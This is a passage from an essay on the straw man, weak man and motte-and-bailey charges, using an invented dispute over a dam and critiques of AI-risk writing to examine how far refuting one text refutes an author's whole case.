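# Judging a critique of one text when the author's stronger arguments are made elsewhere

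## The dispute and what has to be decided

Critics usually respond to a particular text, such as an essay, a talk or a popular book, which rarely contains all of the author's reasons for a view. Often a critic refutes something short, and the author replies that the real argument is in a longer book or an older paper, which the critic should have read. The critic suspects this is an excuse, and the two then argue more about who is being unfair than about the subject.

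The author accuses the critic of attacking a straw man, and the critic accuses the author of using a motte-and-bailey. Judging either charge requires knowing what the critic claimed to have refuted, which the critic often hasn't made clear.

### An invented exchange

Suppose Ruth, a retired engineer, writes a 900-word essay for her local newspaper. She claims that the dam above the town will fail within fifty years. Her reason is that the same firm built a dam of the same design in the next valley, and that dam has already failed.

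Daniel, a geologist, publishes a reply. The dam in the next valley stood on gypsum, which dissolves in water, and failed because the ground washed out from under it. The town's dam stands on granite, so the other dam's failure is no guide to what will happen to this one. Daniel ends by announcing that the case against the town's dam has collapsed.

Ruth writes back that this is a straw man. She says she used the comparison because newspaper readers would remember it, and that her real argument is in her book, where she goes through thirty years of measurements of water seeping through the dam and finds that the leak is growing. Daniel answers that she is retreating. He says she told newspaper readers that the dam would fail, and now that somebody has checked, she wants to talk about leaks, which every old dam has.

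Assume that Daniel has the geology right, and that he has not read the book.

### The two charges

A critic commits the straw man fallacy by attributing to someone a position they do not hold, refuting it, and claiming to have refuted their actual position. Misdescribing a position is a straw man only if the critic uses the misdescription to attack the other person's argument.

In a motte-and-bailey, someone makes an ambitious claim, defends only a modest one when a critic objects, and then returns to the ambitious one. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel, in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, named the two claims after parts of a medieval castle. The ambitious claim is the bailey, the pleasant open land the owner wanted, and the modest claim is the motte, the dank stone tower he put up with only during attacks.

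Neither charge is easy to settle from the exchange. In his 1996 paper *The straw man fallacy*, Walton takes three conditions for the fallacy from a textbook by Johnson and Blair: the critic attributes a position to the opponent, the opponent's actual position is different, and the critic attacks the attributed position as though the opponent held it. Daniel attributed a position to Ruth and attacked it, but whether the second condition is met depends on what counts as her position. Ruth did write what Daniel says she wrote, so he has described her position correctly if it is whatever the essay contains, but has left out most of it if it is everything she has argued about the dam. Walton takes a person's position to be their whole commitment set, meaning all the propositions they have committed themselves to in the course of a discussion. He also admits that it can be hard to work out what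 belongs in that set, and that the parties may end up arguing about it. Here they could argue about whether a book Ruth wrote for engineers belongs to a discussion she began in a newspaper.

Daniel has to read the book to know whether his charge is right. If the book concludes, like the essay, that the dam will fail within fifty years, Ruth has offered a different argument for the same claim. If it concludes only that the leak is growing, she has moved to a smaller claim, though a motte-and-bailey would also require her to go back to the larger one afterwards.

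Accusations of straw man and motte-and-bailey arguments tend to appear together. The blogger Scott Alexander explained why in Slate Star Codex's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte*, crediting the observation to a friend. A critic who uses a straw man replaces a strong position with a weak one that is easier to attack, while an author who uses a motte and bailey replaces a weak position with a strong one that is easier to defend. Anyone who knows both terms can therefore answer one charge with the other, and Alexander imagines two people shouting the names of fallacies at each other. His remedy is to argue about specific propositions rather than a vague cloud of ideas. He thinks that if it is at all difficult to tell who is cheating, the discussion went wrong several steps earlier.

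This is good advice, but Ruth and Daniel could follow it and still be stuck. They both understand the specific claim at issue, that the dam will fail within fifty years. They have not agreed on how much Daniel's point about the granite is supposed to establish.

### Four conclusions a critic may draw

Daniel wrote that "the case against the dam" had collapsed. He could have meant any of four things, which differ in their scope, that is, in what he claims to have refuted:

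1. *This text's argument fails.* Ruth's essay contains no good reason to expect the dam to fail.
2. *The author's whole case fails.* Nothing Ruth has published on the dam contains one.
3. *The author believes something false.* Ruth believes that the dam will fail within fifty years, and it will not.
4. *The school believes something false.* Ruth belongs to a society of people who worry about the valley's dams, and what the society believes about them is wrong.

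The granite supports the first. Ruth's essay gave one reason, which works only if whatever brought down the other dam could also bring down this one, and it could not. To show this, Daniel needed a geological map and a fair reading of the essay, but not her book. Ruth cannot rescue the comparison by pointing to better arguments elsewhere. The result matters because far more people will have read the newspaper than the book, and those who believed Ruth because of the dam in the next valley have lost that reason.

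It does not support the second. A dam on sound granite can still leak through its own body, and Daniel has not addressed the thirty years of measurements. If he means that Ruth's whole case has failed, he is attacking a straw man. Stuart Chase's 1956 book, which contains the earliest textbook account of the fallacy that Walton found, describes it as taking a few stray features of a position, building a dummy around them and knocking it down. Walton explains that the critic treats a small part of someone's position as though it represented the larger one.

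Suppose Ruth gives the measurements in her book but interprets them by comparison with the other dam, arguing that because it leaked at this rate just before it failed, this one will fail too. Then the objection about the granite damages the book as well as the essay, because both rely on the same comparison. Refuting one short text can undermine an author's whole case when the rest of the case depends on the step that failed. But Daniel would have to read the book to show that its argument depends on the comparison. In the exchange as described, the seepage argument does not.

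To reach the third conclusion, that Ruth's belief is false, Daniel needs evidence about the dam itself, such as a clean inspection or a good record for similar dams on granite. Suppose he does read the book and discovers that the gauge was faulty and the measurements are worthless. This establishes the second conclusion, but it doesn't show that the dam will stand. The dam might still fail next spring from a cause that neither of them has thought of, in which case Ruth would have been right for bad reasons.

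The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives an example with the same gap. Someone claims that industrialization is the cause of global warming. An opponent refutes the wilder claim that all the ills of mankind are due to industrialization, and leaves the impression that the first claim has been refuted too. The opponent makes two mistakes, according to the entry. The person never made the wilder claim, and even if she had, its falsity would not make the milder one false. The second mistake matters here because a critic can make it even when quoting accurately. Daniel quoted Ruth accurately, but he can still make it if he moves from "her argument is bad" to "her conclusion is false".

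In fairness to Daniel, failed arguments do affect what one should believe. If Ruth has studied the dam for thirty years and none of her reasons holds up, readers are left with what they had reason to believe before she wrote. Most dams do not fail, so most readers will find that fairly reassuring. But the reassurance comes from the general record of dams, and the critic should say so, because someone who was already more worried about dams can accept all his criticisms and remain worried.

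(The third conclusion does not need the first two, either. A really thorough inspection could show that the dam is sound without telling anyone where Ruth's reasoning went astray.)

The fourth conclusion is even further from being established. Other members of the society may never have mentioned the dam in the next valley. Some may worry about floods overtopping the dam, others about earthquakes, and some may disagree with Ruth about this dam altogether. Walton points out that belonging to the Conservative Party does not make a person's views conservative in every respect. He also repeats a warning from another textbook author, Trudy Govier, that misrepresentation is harder to detect when the target is a general position, such as feminism or the belief in free will, rather than one person's stated words. The critic then has to rely on background knowledge of what such people think, with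 no quotation to check it against.

Critics of a group can also make an error that cannot arise with a single consistent author. Walton quotes the logician Augustus De Morgan, who noticed in 1847 that people take one premise from some members of a party and another premise from others, then attribute the conclusion to the whole party. Suppose half of Ruth's society thinks that any dangerous dam must come down at once, but that this dam is safe. The other half thinks that this dam is dangerous, but that engineers should repair it. A critic who combines the first half's principle with the second half's belief that this dam is dangerous can report that the society wants it down at once, even though no member wants it down.

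### Why the problem is common in debates about AI risk

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, holds that nobody is on track to solve alignment before companies build machines smarter than people, and that the default outcome is human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known writer, co-founded it in 2000. Nate Soares, a former engineer at Google and Microsoft, is its president. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and related subjects, in 2009, using his earlier blog posts as its first material, according to the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site.

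People who worry about AI have made their case in many places, as MIRI's account of its own history shows. Between 2006 and 2012, Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts on human reasoning, morality and AI, which later became a book. MIRI also co-founded an annual conference. From 2013 to 2018 it concentrated on foundational mathematics and ran workshops for researchers. In 2021 and 2022 it published write-ups on strategy and a series of dialogues with other alignment researchers, and from 2023 it turned to the general public and policymakers. In 2025 it released a briefing, a short explainer and a draft international agreement, and Yudkowsky and Soares published a popular book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which has further resources online. A blog reader in 2007 and a legislator in 2025 need different things explained, so almost any one of these texts leaves out something its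 author has argued at length elsewhere. The views have also changed. MIRI began with the aim of accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI and now wants AI development stopped until someone has solved alignment, so a critic who quotes this material has to check its date.

This dispute is also harder to check than the one about the dam. Ruth and Daniel can send someone up the hill with a gauge, but nobody can inspect a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) because nobody has built one. More of the dispute therefore depends on what people wrote and what they meant by it.

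Critics complain about the spread too, with some reason. Barnett (2023), in *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?*, asked effective altruists for the best article, or set of articles, arguing for a more than 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). He disagreed with the usual case at a dozen points and wanted to respond to direct quotations. The obvious candidate was a long report by Joseph Carlsmith, but it had originally put the risk at only 5% before 2070, so Carlsmith was a doubtful spokesman for people who were more worried. Carlsmith had since raised the figure, and Barnett could not tell whether he had found new arguments or come to find the old ones stronger. After hearing from readers, Barnett leaned towards two other texts that researchers still felt comfortable endorsing. He preferred to leave MIRI's arguments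 aside because they had already attracted plenty of criticism.

Two years later he did challenge MIRI's side. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) begin *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* by protesting that there is "no single text that unifies the AI safety community", and they settle on Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the nearest thing to a canonical case. That choice is understandable, but it means that a critique of one book has to serve as a reply to a community, and a reader who doesn't notice the difference could easily reach all four conclusions.

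The opposite suspicion is just as common. The title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is also its thesis. *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse*, a post on LessWrong, grants that people may reasonably fear a trap in which, if they agree to the thesis, others will take them to have agreed to Yudkowsky's whole way of thinking about the problem, or to a huge regulatory apparatus.

Some critics limit their conclusion in advance. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out a version of the argument for AI risk step by step, then lists gaps in it, with the warning that any of them may already be answered in the "countless writings on this topic that I haven't read". Its objections apply to the argument as stated there, so a reader would have to look elsewhere to find out whether anyone has made a better one.

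## Straw man, weak man and hollow man

When Ruth calls Daniel's reply a straw man, she might mean that he got her argument wrong, or that he got it right but chose a weak one to answer. Logic textbooks mostly describe the first mistake, but Daniel can make the second without making the first.

### Getting the argument wrong

The three conditions that Walton takes from Johnson and Blair are easier to test with letters. M and N are two people arguing, Q and R are two positions, and M commits the fallacy if:

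1. M attributes Q to N;
2. N's position is not Q but R; and
3. M criticises Q as though N held it.

In Walton's example, Arlene and Bob are arguing about pollution laws. Bob takes a moderate environmentalist position. Arlene tells him that people like him want to return the planet to its state hundreds of years ago, that he is therefore committed to abolishing all private property and industrial manufacturing, and that this would cause terrible unemployment. Arlene is M, Bob is N, Q is the abolition of property and industry, and R is whatever moderate regulation Bob actually wants. Arlene attributes Q to Bob and then attacks it for its consequences. All three conditions hold, since R would let most factories keep operating.

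Arlene's attack on Q is sound enough, since abolishing manufacturing would put a lot of people out of work. Stevens (2021), in *Fooling the Victim*, points out that a critic's reasoning can be free of mistakes, and that the problem appears only when somebody compares the critic's version of the argument with what the other person said. So anyone judging the case needs to know what Bob actually said. If he had called last week for closing every factory in the country, Arlene's description of his view would have been roughly right, though rude. Her intentions matter less, because Stevens allows that a straw man can come from an innocent misunderstanding.

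Most distortions are smaller than Arlene's. Walton cites a list by van Eemeren and Grootendorst that includes leaving out qualifications and making a limited statement absolute. The philosophers Aikin and Casey (2014), in *Don't Feed The Trolls*, give an example from their own profession. Philo says that many people want the American Philosophical Association to amend its job interviews, which are expensive, inconvenient and stressful. Sophia replies that completely abandoning the system is hardly desirable. Changing "amend" to "abandon" is enough to make her reply a straw man.

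Daniel has not done this. Let Q be the argument he attributes to Ruth's essay, that the town's dam will fail because its twin in the next valley failed. The essay makes exactly that argument, so Q and R are the same and the second condition is false. Daniel's account would be accurate even if Ruth had written the essay hastily and later regretted it. A critique that reports a text accurately cannot be a straw man of that text, however narrow or bad the text is.

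(Accuracy takes more than correct quotation, though. If the essay had said that the comparison was only an illustration and that the evidence was in the book, a critic who left that sentence out would be refuting an argument the essay did not make.)

### Picking the wrong argument

*Two Forms of the Straw Man* (Talisse and Aikin, 2006) distinguishes two forms of the fallacy, and Ribeiro (2008) restates the distinction in *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* In the representation form, a critic misrepresents the strength of an opponent's specific argument. In the selection form, which Talisse and Aikin identified, a critic may describe each argument accurately but chooses a relatively weak opponent to discuss, and so misrepresents the strength of the opposition in general or the state of the whole debate.

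Aikin and Casey call the selection form of the straw man the weak man, and they apply the term to choosing among one person's arguments as well as choosing among people. In their three-step account, the critic selects the weakest of the opponent's actual arguments, defeats it, and then draws or implies a larger conclusion about the opponent or the opponent's case.

In their example, Serenity defends locavorism, the movement to eat local, seasonal food. She says that it does not depend on fertiliser made with a lot of petroleum, avoids hauling food across the country, and keeps local farms going. Archer replies that it saves very little transport fuel and is therefore ludicrous. He may be right about the fuel, but Serenity's reasons are independent, so she can give up that one and keep the other two.

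Daniel's reply also becomes a weak man once he announces that the case against the dam has collapsed, because his critique, though accurate, addresses only Ruth's essay. Her complaint about a straw man is correct if she uses the term broadly, as Talisse and Aikin do when they count selection as one of its forms, but not if she means that he misreported her. It would help if she said which she meant.

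Ruth must also support her charge. "Weak" is a comparison, so she needs to have made a better argument elsewhere, not just written other things. If her book only made ten more comparisons with ten more dams on gypsum, the essay would be a fair sample of it. She does not need to show that Daniel went looking for her worst work, because his readers get the wrong idea of her case even if he just read the newspaper, as he probably did.

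A critic of Ruth's society can do the same with people, by answering the member who writes the silliest letters. The internet slang for this is "nutpicking", after the habit of searching comment sections for the most absurd supporters of a view.

### Inventing the opponent

Aikin and Casey added a third form, the hollow man, in 2011. The critic invents a silly position, attributes it to a vaguely defined group, refutes it, and suggests that the group is not worth talking to. Their example is a 2012 *Wall Street Journal* column by Peggy Noonan about public insults to women. Noonan wrote that some left-wing men think their support for abortion rights entitles them to talk this way, and she composed a first-person speech for these men without identifying anyone who held the attitude. Johnson and Blair's conditions are hard to apply here because there is no particular N whose real position a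 reader could look up.

The phrase "some say" is a warning sign, but it does not prove that the opponent is imaginary. American presidents traditionally do not name their opponents in the State of the Union address, though those opponents exist. The test is whether the critic could name somebody who holds the view, if asked. If Daniel wrote that some people in the valley believe concrete turns to dust after fifty years, Ruth could reasonably ask him who they are. De Morgan's composite party, with one premise from each wing, is also close to a hollow man. Its members are real, but none of them holds the view that the critic refutes.

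A critic who sticks to one named essay can hardly make this error. The risk arises when the critic goes from discussing the author to discussing what "these people" think.

### What answering one argument implies

Taken literally, Daniel's remarks about gypsum and granite concern one comparison between two dams. Readers who conclude from them that Ruth has no case are supplying a step of their own. Written out, the reasoning goes like this:

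1. The critic has refuted argument A, which the author really made.
2. A critic who answers only one argument answers the best one available.
3. So A is the best argument the author has.
4. So the author has no good argument.

Critics seldom state step 2, but without it nothing follows about the author's other arguments. Aikin and Casey derive it from the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which listeners assume that speakers are trying to be relevant and to say things they have good grounds for. Suppose a buyer asks a mechanic about a used car and the mechanic says only that the radio is broken. The buyer will conclude that the engine is all right, because a mechanic who knew about a cracked engine block would surely have mentioned it before the radio. In the same way, newspaper readers will assume that a geologist who knew of thirty years of seepage measurements would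 have discussed them instead of the other dam.

Most people cannot read everything on both sides, so they rely on critics to choose which arguments are worth answering. Assuming that a critic has chosen well is usually sensible, but it is also why a weak man can mislead readers even when every sentence in it is true.

How strongly readers assume that a critique addresses the author's best arguments depends on what they think they are reading. People expect a book review to judge the book, and a bad review of a cookbook is little evidence of how good the cook's restaurant is. An article headed "Why Ruth is wrong about the dam" strongly encourages the assumption, unlike one headed "A mistake about gypsum".

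A speaker can also cancel such an implication in a few words. The mechanic can say that he only looked at the dashboard. Daniel can write that he has read only the newspaper essay and has not checked the measurements Ruth published elsewhere. AI Impacts does this for its list of counterarguments by warning readers about the writings its author had not read. A critic can instead assert something like step 2 openly. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu nearly do this when they pick Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the closest thing to a canonical case. They may be wrong about that, but they have given readers a claim to check.

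An explicit limit does not always work. If Daniel says in his first paragraph that he is discussing only the essay, but says in his last that the case against the dam has collapsed, he has withdrawn the limit, and people will remember the last paragraph. A limit also does little good if he replies to each of Ruth's letters to the editor for ten years, always with the proper disclaimer, but never addresses the book. Each reply is fair on its own, but together they suggest that the letters contain her whole case.

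A critic can also get around his own disclaimer by attacking the author's competence. Aikin and Casey hold that these tactics become fallacious when a critic uses them to end an argument too early and to cast undeserved doubt on the opponent's competence. Daniel might write that he is discussing only this essay, but that nobody capable of writing it deserves a hearing on dams. He would be telling readers to ignore the book when his refutation covers only the essay.

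Critics cannot list everything they have not read, and they don't need to. The disclaimer only has to cover the gap between what the critic examined and what readers will take the critic to have concluded, and one sentence is normally enough. A critic who plainly concludes only that one essay's argument fails has very little to disclaim.

### When a weak opponent is a fair target

Teachers often answer weak arguments, and Ribeiro asked whether philosophy professors commit the selection form as part of their ordinary duties. Aikin and Casey think it would be very hard to teach philosophy without doing something that looks like it. Introductory logic books are full of arguments that few sensible people would make, because the exercises are meant to teach the form of a mistake, and readers don't take them as examples of what most people think. Distortion can also be harmless in teaching. A music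 teacher who tells a pupil that she sounds like a tortured cat misdescribes her playing to get her to listen to her intonation.

Another of their examples is closer to Daniel's situation. Brad says he has heard quite a few arguments against gay marriage in the conservative press. Angelina says she heard a particularly bad one from a blogger, who argued that if homosexuals could marry, nothing would prevent him from marrying his box turtle. She has probably picked the weakest of these arguments, but she says it is a bad one, Brad has just said there are others, and she draws no conclusion about them.

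Aikin and Casey add that weak arguments may have many adherents and take up time in a debate that could go to better ones, so someone has to refute them. An essay that half the town has read is therefore a good target, even if Ruth were to think it the worst thing she ever wrote. A critic who says "I am answering this because people believe it" explains the choice without suggesting that the essay is the best the other side can do. I think this is the strongest defence available to critics of popular texts, and they could use it more often.

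### Harsh readings that are still reasonable

Some restatements that look like straw men are fair criticism. Stevens reports Marcin Lewiński's 2011 argument that the same interpretation can count as a straw man where people owe each other a charitable reading, but not where nobody can expect charity. Lewiński proposed asking whether the setting's rules for interpreting people's words are precise or loose, and whether the participants expect constructive help or criticism from each other.

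Lewiński thinks that in loose and critical settings, much of what a textbook would label a straw man is harsh but reasonable criticism. His examples come from online political arguments, where people have neither the fairly precise rules of a judge reading a contract nor the expectation of help that co-authors have when revising a draft. Suppose Ruth says in the pub that the dam is finished, and Daniel says that she wants the whole valley evacuated. That would be a misreading in an engineering journal, but in the pub it is more like a challenge to say what follows from her view, and she can answer that she doesn't want an evacuation.

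The setting does not excuse every distortion. Stevens takes a clear straw man from Lewiński's later work, in which A complains that a restaurant's food was pretty bland, and expensive for that, and B replies that he didn't find it inedible. She also reports his example of a job candidate who claims to have a number of books and an interviewer who counts only one. This is harder to call a distortion, because the two may only disagree about whether the word "book" covers an edited collection.

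Ruth can correct Daniel in the pub because she is there. Casey, whom Stevens quotes, notes that distortion works especially well on an audience when its victim is not around to respond, so a critic in print has less excuse for a loose paraphrase. Lewiński's two questions are about how a critic may reword what somebody said. Daniel might be able to use them to defend an unkind wording of the essay's argument, but not to defend judging a book he hasn't read.

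### Whether straw men persuade, and who notices

Experimental evidence suggests that straw men are less persuasive than their reputation implies. In 2009 Bizer, Kozak and Holterman gave people statements by two fictitious candidates for public office and asked which candidate they preferred. One candidate used a straw man in some versions of the statements but not in others. Some participants believed the office was in their own state and others that it was in a distant one. *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* (Younis, 2026) reports that the straw man made no difference across the whole sample. It helped the candidate in the distant state but had no effect in the participants' own. It also worked better on people who like to form an opinion quickly, which led Bizer and his colleagues to conclude that it appeals mostly to people who are not thinking carefully about the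 message.

Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald studied wording in three experiments in *What makes a straw man acceptable?* (2019) and published further work in 2021. According to Younis, participants across these studies agreed less with speakers who used a straw man than with comparable speakers who did not. In one experiment, participants found the same distortions less acceptable when they began with the French word *puisque* ("since") than when they did not, perhaps because the word alerts people that the speaker may be attributing a claim to someone who did not make it.

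Younis then ran three experiments with 200 English speakers in each. Every participant read six exchanges about which of two charities should get a donation. Speaker A gave two arguments for one charity. Speaker B restated them accurately, misrepresented them or did not restate them, and then gave the same argument for the other charity in all three versions. In a pre-test, 81 people rated the accuracy of the misrepresentations at 2.54 on a seven-point scale and that of the accurate restatements at 4.88, so readers could tell them apart.

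Misrepresenting the other side lowered Speaker B's ratings by about 0.4 points for trustworthiness and about 0.7 for reasonableness, on seven-point scales, compared with either restating it accurately or not mentioning it. It made no significant difference to how far participants agreed with him or which charity they would choose. Restating the other side accurately did not improve his results over not mentioning it. If this carries over to Daniel, misreporting Ruth would slightly damage his reputation and would not change his readers' opinions about the dam.

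The result on persuasion calls for caution because Speaker B never refuted the arguments he had restated. The experiment therefore tested misdescription without the attack that Johnson and Blair's third condition requires. A critic who also refutes the misdescribed arguments might persuade the audience more or less than Speaker B did.

Oswald and Lewiński argue in *Pragmatics, cognitive heuristics and the straw man fallacy* that fallacies work only while they go unrecognised. They draw on Sally Jackson's research to explain why people miss them, describing listeners who accept what they hear unless it seems inconsistent or the speaker seems untrustworthy, and who stop checking once careful thought takes more effort than the issue is worth to them. This explanation fits Bizer's distant election fairly well.

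Seremeta, Flecken and Andone (2024), in *Fallacies and biases*, tested how straw men affect memory. They showed 20 left-leaning participants 30 political exchanges, 20 of which contained a straw man, with each argument on screen for a little over seven seconds. After the straw man exchanges, participants answered a yes-or-no question about what the first speaker had said. They made more mistakes when the question used the straw man's wording than when it used the original wording, which suggests that the distorted version had entered some participants' memories. Whether the straw man came from the left or the right made no significant difference. However, the sample is tiny, and people who say yes whenever they are unsure would produce much the same pattern.

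Stevens argues that a straw man can fool even the author whose argument it distorts. Many writers on the subject assume it can fool only onlookers, since nobody can be persuaded that she meant something she didn't. But people often remember a conclusion after forgetting some of the steps that led them to it, and if a critic supplies weaker steps, they may accept those as their own and concede. The weaker version can then replace whatever they still remembered. An author who worked out a view long ago and has since written only short summaries of it would be easy to fool in this way, so an author's concession does not quite settle whether the critic got the argument right.

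None of these experiments tested a weak man. Younis's and Seremeta's participants had also just read the original argument, so a distortion was probably as easy to catch as it ever is. Aikin and Casey (2017), in *Straw man*, observe that people can detect a misrepresentation only if they know the correct representation. A newspaper reader can check Daniel's account of the essay by finding last week's paper. But to discover that he has answered the wrong argument, the reader would have to know about the seepage measurements, which neither the essay nor the reply mentions.

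## Which texts fix an author's position

Whether Daniel has misjudged Ruth's case depends on what her case includes. She wrote the essay and the book, and she may also have written a letter to the council in 1998 and made a remark to a neighbour last week. A critic needs a way to decide which of these count.

### What goes into a commitment set

Walton equates a person's position with her commitment set, an idea from the logician Charles Hamblin. The set is like a sheet of paper listing every proposition a person has committed herself to during an argument. Walton adds that commitment is not a psychological notion, so the list may differ from what she privately believes.

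Lewiński (2020), in *Metalinguistic disagreements, underdetermination and the straw man fallacy*, discusses a case in which Barbara argues in public that young parents should get more support because having children is expensive. Alexandre restates this as the view that it is only about the money. Barbara once said in private that it really is just about money, but Lewiński thinks she could still complain in public that Alexandre is twisting her words. Lewiński asks what her "real position" would then be, and doubts that arguers always have one.

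Barbara's private remark is evidence of what she believes, so it matters to a critic who claims that she believes something false. But it does not go on Hamblin's sheet for the public debate.

The sheet covers a single conversation, but an author may publish for thirty years. A critic can adapt the idea by keeping one sheet for each question and dating every entry. Ruth's sheet on the dam then includes the claims in her book, even though she wrote it for engineers, because she published them and has not withdrawn them. The seepage measurements are therefore part of her position, but not part of the argument she gave newspaper readers in her essay.

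### Words as evidence

Walton treats a speaker's exact words, quoted in their proper context, as the ultimate evidence of her position. Walton and Macagno (2019), in *Diagnosing Misattribution of Commitments*, turn this into a nine-step test. In outline, the judge identifies the proposition that the critic attacked and looks for a passage in which the author committed herself to it. If no passage is available, the critic must find one or his attack fails. If there is a passage, the judge decides whether it is close enough to what the critic attributed to her. The verdict can be revised if somebody proposes a better reading.

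Their hardest example is a quarrel between two historians. In 1961 Hugh Trevor-Roper savagely reviewed A. J. P. Taylor's *The Origins of the Second World War*, and Taylor answered with an eleven-row table that set quotations from the review beside the matching passages from his book. In one row, Trevor-Roper says Taylor thought Western statesmen should have conceded all of Hitler's "modest demands". In the matching passage, Taylor writes that a German official told the British in July 1939 that Hitler took account only of deeds, and that they ignored his advice. Taylor does not call the demands modest there or recommend conceding them.

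Trevor-Roper replied that a summary draws on many passages, so comparing it with one quotation proves little. He added that Taylor was too inconsistent for anyone to be sure what he meant. Walton and Macagno think Trevor-Roper had a point about summaries and that the table looked more decisive than it was. Still, a critic whose summary draws on several passages should be able to list them. Trevor-Roper defended himself on some of the table's rows, but not on this one.

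### What the author left unstated

Ruth never wrote down the general rule that connects the dam in the next valley with the town's, so Daniel has to supply it. If he supplies "every dam of this design fails", he can refute her by finding one that has stood for a century. That dam wouldn't refute the milder rule that dams of this design tend to fail. Walton warns that critics are tempted to supply a rule without exceptions when the author needed only a rough one, or to demand that the two sides of an analogy match in every respect. Daniel's actual objection avoids this mistake because it applies even to the milder rule. If gypsum brought down the other dam, its failure is no evidence against the design.

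An author's choice of words may also suggest more than she asserted. In 1999 Al Gore, then the American vice-president, told a television interviewer that while in Congress he "took the initiative in creating the Internet". People joked that he had claimed to have invented it. Walton and Macagno find arguments on both sides. One can say that Franklin Roosevelt took the initiative in creating the atomic bomb without suggesting that he built it. But if someone says that Theodore Roosevelt took the initiative in opening a court in The Hague, it is reasonable to infer that he opened it. They reject the joke's interpretation because Gore was talking about his political initiatives, and because a person who quotes an ambiguous remark needs reasons for preferring one reading.

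They also distinguish stronger from weaker commitments. Speakers cannot deny what their words entail without contradicting themselves, but they can deny what their words merely suggest. If Ruth says the dam will fail within fifty years, she cannot deny that it will fail within a hundred, but she can deny having accused the council of negligence, even if half the town understood her that way.

In the pub, Daniel could ask what followed from Ruth's view by saying that she wanted the valley evacuated. To attribute that position to her in print, he needs to show that she stated it, or give a good argument that she could not consistently reject it.

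### Withdrawn claims and later explanations

According to Walton, an author who is present is in a privileged position to say what her view is now, but her earlier statements still determine what she was committed to when she made them. Suppose Ruth announces next month that she was wrong to compare the two dams. A critic who still describes the comparison as her view after that misrepresents her. Daniel's original reply remains correct. Another critic might reasonably refute the comparison again, because some people will have read the essay and missed the retraction, but he should mention that she has given it up.

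An author does not withdraw a claim just by no longer repeating it. Ruth may have dropped the comparison from her talks because she no longer believes it, or because she was bored with it. Until she explains why, a critic can still attribute it to her, giving the date she made it.

An author's later explanations are more awkward to rely on. In Lewiński's example, a job candidate is challenged about how many books he has written, and he explains that his count included co-authored books, one that is not out yet and one he has not even submitted. He has not exactly contradicted himself, but he gave the explanation just when he needed it.

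Suppose Ruth now says that by "fail" she meant only that the dam would hold less water than it should. She can decide what she means by the word from now on, but her explanation is just one piece of evidence among several about what she meant in the essay. If she wrote about a wave reaching the primary school, the explanation doesn't fit the essay. If she defined "fail" this way in a book ten years earlier, that is much better evidence than a letter she wrote the week after Daniel's reply. The same checks apply to the note that Yudkowsky attached to "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" in 2024.

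A late explanation can still be true, because authors often learn that a sentence is ambiguous only when somebody misreads it. The timing is a reason to look for other evidence, but it does not show that the author made the explanation up.

### Skinner's warning about coherence

Anyone who combines an essay, a book and thirty years of letters into one position will be tempted to make them agree. In *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas*, the historian Quentin Skinner (1969) accused scholars of assuming that each classic political writer had a system, and then explaining away whatever did not fit it. John Locke's earliest political writings were markedly authoritarian, yet scholars went on labelling his politics liberal, even though he would have rejected in his thirties the liberal views he held in his fifties. Skinner also complains that when two passages conflict, interpreters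 seem not to consider that the writer may have contradicted himself.

People defending a living author can make the same mistake. Suppose Ruth writes in her book that she expects the dam to last another century with repairs. A friend might say that she was assuming no repairs in the essay. That may be right, but she may also have changed her mind or exaggerated for the newspaper. The friend should be able to point to a sentence in which Ruth mentions the condition. Critics also make this mistake when they combine remarks from 1998 and 2020 and refute a theory she held in neither year.

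Skinner concedes that some writers worked out a fully coherent set of doctrines, and suggests Hobbes as an example. Readers can reasonably start by assuming that a careful author is consistent, especially within one book, but they are wrong to keep assuming it when her passages conflict.

Skinner's own work raised the same difficulty. When he collected his essays in *Visions of Politics*, he revised almost all of them to bring them up to date. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books found it ironic that Skinner, who had argued against finding coherence in the classics, took such trouble to impose it on himself, and sent readers back to the originals. Critics of online essays have more reason to note which version they read, because when an author revises a web page, the old version may not be kept in any library.

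Skinner recommends asking what the author could have intended to communicate, writing at that time for that audience. A reader must understand both what the words mean and how the author meant readers to take them. For example, someone who takes a joke as a serious claim and refutes it has misunderstood it, even if he could define every word.

*The Role of Contexts in Understanding and Explanation* partly dissents, arguing that studying the language around a text is a valuable habit but not necessary for understanding it. This seems right for a newspaper essay, whose readers live in the same town and decade as the author. A critic needs more background for a text that is old or written for a small group with its own vocabulary.

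### Concepts that came later

Critics sometimes describe a text in terms that its author never had. Skinner's example is Marsilius of Padua, a medieval writer who made some remarks, taken from Aristotle, about the executive role of a ruler and the legislative role of the people. Modern scholars have debated whether Marsilius had a doctrine of the separation of powers. Skinner calls the debate meaningless because the doctrine grew out of historical thinking that began some two centuries after Marsilius died, so he cannot have meant to contribute to it. Hull (1979) is more sympathetic to reading the past from the present in *In Defense of Presentism*, but he also thinks it is a mistake to give Darwin's word "gemmule" a later meaning.

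The blog post *Jardine on benign and vicious* (2012) quotes the historian of science Nick Jardine asking whether historians may ever describe past works in terms that the people involved did not have. Critics can hardly avoid doing this, and it does no harm if they separate what an author claimed from how the argument applies to later cases. Nobody writing about AI in 2007 made a claim about ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022. An argument from 2007 may still have consequences for chatbots, and a critic can test them as long as he doesn't present them as the author's predictions.

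J. G. A. Pocock, another historian of political thought, similarly distinguishes work that is merely not historical from work that is falsely historical. A philosopher may read an old text and pursue whatever thoughts it suggests, but he creates confusion when he presents those thoughts as history.

### Two arguments about how much a critic must read

Daniel could defend his decision not to read the book like this:

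1. Ruth's essay gives its readers reasons to believe that the dam will fail.
2. Most of those readers will never open her book, so they accept or reject the claim on the strength of the essay.
3. Whether the reasons in the essay support the claim does not depend on what other reasons Ruth has published.
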